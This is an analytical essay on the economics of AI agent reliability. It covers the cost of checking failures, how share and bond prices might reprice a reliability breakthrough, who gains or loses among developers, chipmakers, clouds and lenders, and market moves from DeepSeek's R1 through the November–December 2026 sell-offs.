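Raising reliability from 80% to 99% saves $28 a task when an unnoticed failure costs $1,000. It saves only $8 when the failure costs $10,000, because the firm still has to check every result. As a rule of thumb, checking is not worthwhile when an unnoticed failure costs less than the price of a check divided by the failure rate. That limit is about $3,000 at 99% reliability and $30,000 at 99.9%.

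Reliability therefore produces financial returns first where failures cost little, or are caught early enough to cost little. A firm could hand routine letters over to AI long before it handed over tax returns. A law requiring a person to check every result would remove most of the benefit, since the cost could never fall below about $32.

If a program can catch every failure at practically no cost, the firm needs no human checks even at an 80% success rate, and each accepted task costs $2.50. Raising the success rate to 99% saves only about another 50 cents per task. This probably helps explain why coding agents already sell well, and it means that much of the new revenue from a break in the plateau would have to come from work that no program can test.

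Developers don't automatically share in these savings. At $2 an attempt, a developer's revenue per accepted task falls from $2.50 to $2 because the improved agent needs fewer attempts. If unnoticed failures cost $1,000, a developer without rivals could raise its price by up to $28 before the firm would prefer the old agent. But if a rival's agent were just as reliable, competition would hold the price near the cost of running the agent, and the firm would keep nearly all of the saving.

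### Pricing in a break

Share prices already include a guess about whether agents will become reliable. Suppose an asset would be worth 3 after a break and 0.7 without one. If P is the chance of a break, then

value today = 3 × P + 0.7 × (1 − P)

At P = 10%, the asset is worth 0.93. If strong evidence persuaded investors that P was 40%, the asset would be worth 1.62, a gain of 74%, before any company earned more. This is a repricing, a change in market value that comes from revised expectations.

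Prices can also fall while the technology improves. If investors had assumed a 40% chance and then came to think it was 30%, the asset's value would fall by 14%, to 1.39. A new model that is better than the last one can still lower the price if investors had expected more.

The calculation so far holds interest rates constant. Suppose the asset's cash arrives in 20 years and investors discount it at 8% a year, so that a dollar paid then is worth about 21 cents today. If news of a break also raises the discount rate to 10%, that dollar is worth about 15 cents. The asset's value then rises from 0.93 to 1.12 instead of 1.62. The gain shrinks from 74% to about 21%, and at a discount rate of about 11% it disappears.

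If the cash arrives in five years instead, the gain at a 10% rate is still 59%. Chips that must earn back their cost within six years are therefore much less sensitive to interest rates than a share price that depends on profits in the 2040s. For a company like Anthropic, whose price is based on investors expecting years of rapid growth, higher rates could cancel a good part of the benefit from better models.

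### Who would gain and who would lose?

AI developers have the most to gain, because reliable agents would let them charge for finished work. But they could keep doing so only if they stayed ahead of cheaper rivals. On 1 December Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo and Nvidia released new models of its own, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). If rivals like these could match a reliable agent within months, most of the extra profit would disappear.

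Developers' fixed computing contracts magnify both gains and losses, because the payments stay the same whether sales rise or fall. Regulation could reduce developers' sales by delaying new models, or it might protect the leading developers if only large companies could afford to comply.

Chipmakers' sales depend on how many tasks customers buy and how much compute each task takes. Compute per task rises if an agent checks its work ten times and falls if it gets the work right on the first attempt. If compute per task fell by 90%, customers would have to buy ten times as many tasks to keep demand for chips level.

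Chip sales also depend on having data centres to put the chips in. In November, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to be added in the US in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*. Local opposition and limited power supplies could therefore hold back Nvidia's sales even if customers wanted far more AI.

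The same shortage might help cloud companies that already own data centres, because they could charge more if demand for agents grew and nobody could build. On 4 November, the day after US midterm elections in which voters rejected data centres, chipmakers' shares fell while those of the largest cloud companies held up, partly on hopes that slower construction would rein in spending, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026). This is weak evidence that a shortage would help cloud companies, because their shares fell too the next day. They also risk owning outdated equipment. If a new chip does the same work for a third of the cost, the rent on an old one has to fall by about two-thirds to compete.

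Lenders to data centres gain little from a break because a borrower never repays more than it owes. Suppose a loan falls due in a single payment five years from now, and is worth 1 after a break and 0.9 without one. Raising the chance of a break from 10% to 40% lifts its value from 0.91 to 0.94, or about 3%. If the discount rate also rises from 8% to 10%, the loan loses about 9%, leaving the lender roughly 6% worse off although the borrower has become safer. (A loan whose interest rate moves with the market avoids most of this loss.)

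Default is the greater danger for these lenders. The Korea Times reported that the price of five-year insurance against a CoreWeave default rose to a record on 5 November. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a smaller company that buys AI chips and rents them out. A long lease with a developer makes such a company's debts safer, but only while the developer can pay. A break from the plateau that benefited one developer could bankrupt another, along with the landlords and lenders that depended on it.

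Reliable agents could raise or lower the value of software companies. Many charge by the user, so a client that replaced 80 of 100 staff with agents might need only 20 licences. But agents would still need software to store accounts, contracts and customer records, and reliable records are one of the few things an agent can check its work against. Software companies can also sell their own agents, and price competition between AI developers would lower the software companies' costs. The companies most at risk are those whose products mainly help people do jobs that an agent could do alone.

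Firms that use AI would at first keep the savings shown in the cost table, but they too have competitors. If every accounting firm cut the cost of a task from $40 to $13, fees would fall and clients would get most of the benefit. The economy would gain, but no firm's shares would become much more valuable. At the start of December, the S&P 500 (an index of large US companies) was trading at about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Investors who expected agents to raise profits across the economy would normally pay more than that, although high interest rates may be offsetting some of their optimism.

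### Would a break raise interest rates?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think it would if people expected it to transform the economy. Their paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. A simplified version of their argument is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly risk that AI kills everyone, g the expected growth in consumption, and γ a measure of how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. People who expect to die have less reason to save as well. If γ is 1, two extra percentage points of yearly growth raise the rate by two points, as in the discounting example. A 2% yearly risk of extinction does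 the same, so a rise in rates wouldn't show whether investors had become hopeful or afraid.

The economists found that across countries and periods, real interest rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. In an early version of the work, published in January 2023, they concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. They considered interest rates a better guide than share prices because faster growth raises both profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and because the biggest winners may be companies whose shares the public can't yet buy.

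Markets may have been wrong, since few bond traders had thought hard about advanced AI in 2023. A trader who disagreed with the market would have had to hold a losing position for years before the evidence appeared. The formula also treats everybody as one average person. If the gains went mostly to shareholders while workers feared for their jobs, workers might save more, which would push interest rates down.

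Even if the theory is right, only a very large change in growth would produce a clear signal. An agent that saved accountants some time would be worth a lot of money without noticeably changing economic growth. The discounting example therefore applies to a break that transforms much of the economy, and a break limited to certain kinds of office work might leave interest rates unchanged.

High rates in late 2026 are poor evidence that investors have changed their minds. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.08% on 2 December, but traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week because of inflation. Consumers expected prices to rise by 3.5% over the next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). Heavy borrowing to build data centres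 may also push rates up, whether or not anyone expects the spending to pay off.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi looked for a more direct effect by measuring how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields on government, inflation-protected and corporate bonds typically fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, as less likely.

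This result doesn't fit the simple view that better AI raises interest rates. It may only show that the models disappointed investors, because markets react to how a release compares with what investors expected. The sample is also small, and inflation reports and central bank decisions can affect yields over several weeks. More releases would help only if researchers could separate those that surprised investors from those that didn't.

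On 20 November 2026, for example, ten-year yields fell by 0.12 percentage points, to about 4.93%, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Plummet To Seven-Month Lows As Anthropic Plunges*. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude the same day, so a study of AI news might record the fall as the bond market's response. But share prices were also falling sharply, and frightened investors often buy government bonds. The same thing happened on 25 November, without any comparable AI news.

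### DeepSeek and the software sell-off

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in value of any company. DeepSeek had released its R1 reasoning model a week earlier, and had apparently spent so little on training it that investors worried good models would need less compute, and therefore fewer chips. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, at less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

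The gains and losses fit that explanation well. Shares in Broadcom, another chip company, fell about as much as Nvidia's, and shares in electricity producers that hoped to supply data centres fell further. Apple and Salesforce, which could expect to use AI more cheaply, rose. The timing fits less well, because R1 had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month, but the differences between companies are hard to explain by general nervousness.

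Nvidia regained about 9% the next day, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Demand for AI evidently grew faster than the compute needed per task fell. Nvidia might have sold even more without DeepSeek's low costs, but investors who assumed a fixed amount of AI work were badly wrong. Investors could make the same mistake after a breakthrough in reliability, because fewer failed attempts would reduce the compute needed per task, but firms would find far more tasks worth giving to an agent.

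Shares in some software companies also fell on 3 February 2026, shortly after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, do more specialised jobs, including legal ones. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and software, fell about 16%, and LegalZoom fell about 20%. Investors seem to have expected agents to replace software as well as use it.

The cost calculation suggests that investors were early. A mistake in a contract can be expensive and may stay hidden for years, so legal work is among the last work that a firm should stop checking. But a lawyer who checks everything may still find an agent better value than an existing subscription. Share prices also have to reflect losses that may come years later, and even unreliable add-ons could lead investors to think a reliable successor was more likely.

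The worry later spread to software companies' lenders. By March, private loans to these companies were showing early signs of stress, though there was no full credit crisis. Lenders again stood to share the losses if AI replaced a borrower's product, but to receive only their interest if AI improved it.

### 5 November 2026

METR published its study of faster progress at Anthropic on 5 November. That day, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, its biggest fall since April 2025. Financial Express reported that Nvidia alone lost more than $440 billion of its market value. Investors and analysts at the time attributed the fall to political and financial causes rather than to the study.

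The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the Nasdaq's fall mainly to the Democrats' large midterm victory, which raised fears of tougher AI rules and data centre delays. Lee, in *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*, adds that higher interest rates had already made it harder for neoclouds to raise money. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also links the fall to voters' rejection of data centres.

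The size of the losses at different companies supports these accounts. (The 5 November figure for CoreWeave comes from during the trading day.)

| | 5 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main US index of chip companies | −12% | −11% |
| Nvidia | −9% | −14% |
| CoreWeave | −12% | −12% |
| Meta | −4% | −6% |
| Amazon | −2% | −4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −5.3% |

Companies that depend on new data centres had the heaviest losses on 5 November. Evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster would, if anything, suggest more demand for computing. Chip and neocloud shares had also begun falling the day before METR published its study. The study might have added a little to fears of regulation, but its publication on the same day as the losses doesn't show that it did.

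The market then partly recovered. The S&P 500 gained 2.5% in the week to 13 November, according to CNA's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week* (2026), although shares in the large AI companies slipped at the end of the week.

### 20 November 2026

The next big fall came two weeks later, on 20 November, when the Nasdaq dropped 5.3%. That left it down 10% for the week and lower than at the start of the year. Bomey (2026) calculated in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia's shares had lost 47.5% since 6 October, when the Nasdaq was at its record high.

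Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. They closed that first day up 17% but well below their peak, then fell 9% on the 20th. The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff* attributes the day's losses to this weak debut, the cost of the AI build-out and the prospect of higher interest rates. Segye Ilbo's *나스닥 5.3% 폭락… ‘AI 거품’ 공포에 다우·S&P500도 조정 진입* also cites a Reuters report from that day that US regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia had also lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November.

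Alpöge's announcement was a surprise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post quoted on the blog thezvi, noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected the Riemann Hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. Any effect on share prices would be hard to separate from that of so much other news, and the S&P 500 had already fallen on each of the previous six trading days.

Investors also had good reason to wait. AFP reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that no outsider had verified the proof on the day, and that Alpöge admitted people might view the timing cynically. Independent certification came on Saturday 21 November, and the Nasdaq rose 6.5% the following Monday. It would be as easy to attribute that gain to the certification as to attribute Friday's fall to the proof.

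The usual explanation for Monday is much more convincing. Nvidia's board had brought Huang back, and the company's shares rose 31%, according to International Business Times' *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat*. By Wednesday 25 November, Nvidia was falling again and the Nasdaq was briefly 20% below its high, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Derek Halpenny, an analyst at the bank MUFG, called Huang's return a "sideshow" and thought higher interest rates were undermining confidence in how companies were financing AI's expansion.

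Halpenny's explanation fits the discounting example better than any explanation based on AI capability. A higher interest rate reduces the value of distant profits and makes new data centres more expensive, even if nobody has changed their mind about how good the models will become. Investors can therefore sell AI shares while still believing that a break is likely.

In The Business Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails*, Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, gave a similar reason for his declining enthusiasm. He had lowered his expectations for growth in data-centre spending because data centres would cost more and take longer to build. Slower construction would limit how many reliable agents developers could run at first, but it might let owners of existing capacity charge more for it.

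### A setback at one developer

By 2 December the Nasdaq had climbed 9% from its close on 20 November. On 4 December it fell 2.4% after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Nvidia lost 7.8% and CoreWeave 12.2%. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day, according to the Los Angeles Times. Shares outside technology mostly held up.

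This episode has a clearer link to AI revenue, though here too other news could have affected share prices. Nvidia was under scrutiny over advanced chips that had ended up in China, and a weak jobs report came out the same day. SoftBank's reversal is the best evidence of the link because its shares should be unusually sensitive to OpenAI's prospects.

Anthropic's shares closed that day about 14% higher than on 1 December. Investors may have expected Anthropic to take some of OpenAI's customers. Similarly, if only one developer had a reliable agent, it could gain while its rivals, and the suppliers that had borrowed to serve those rivals, lost money.
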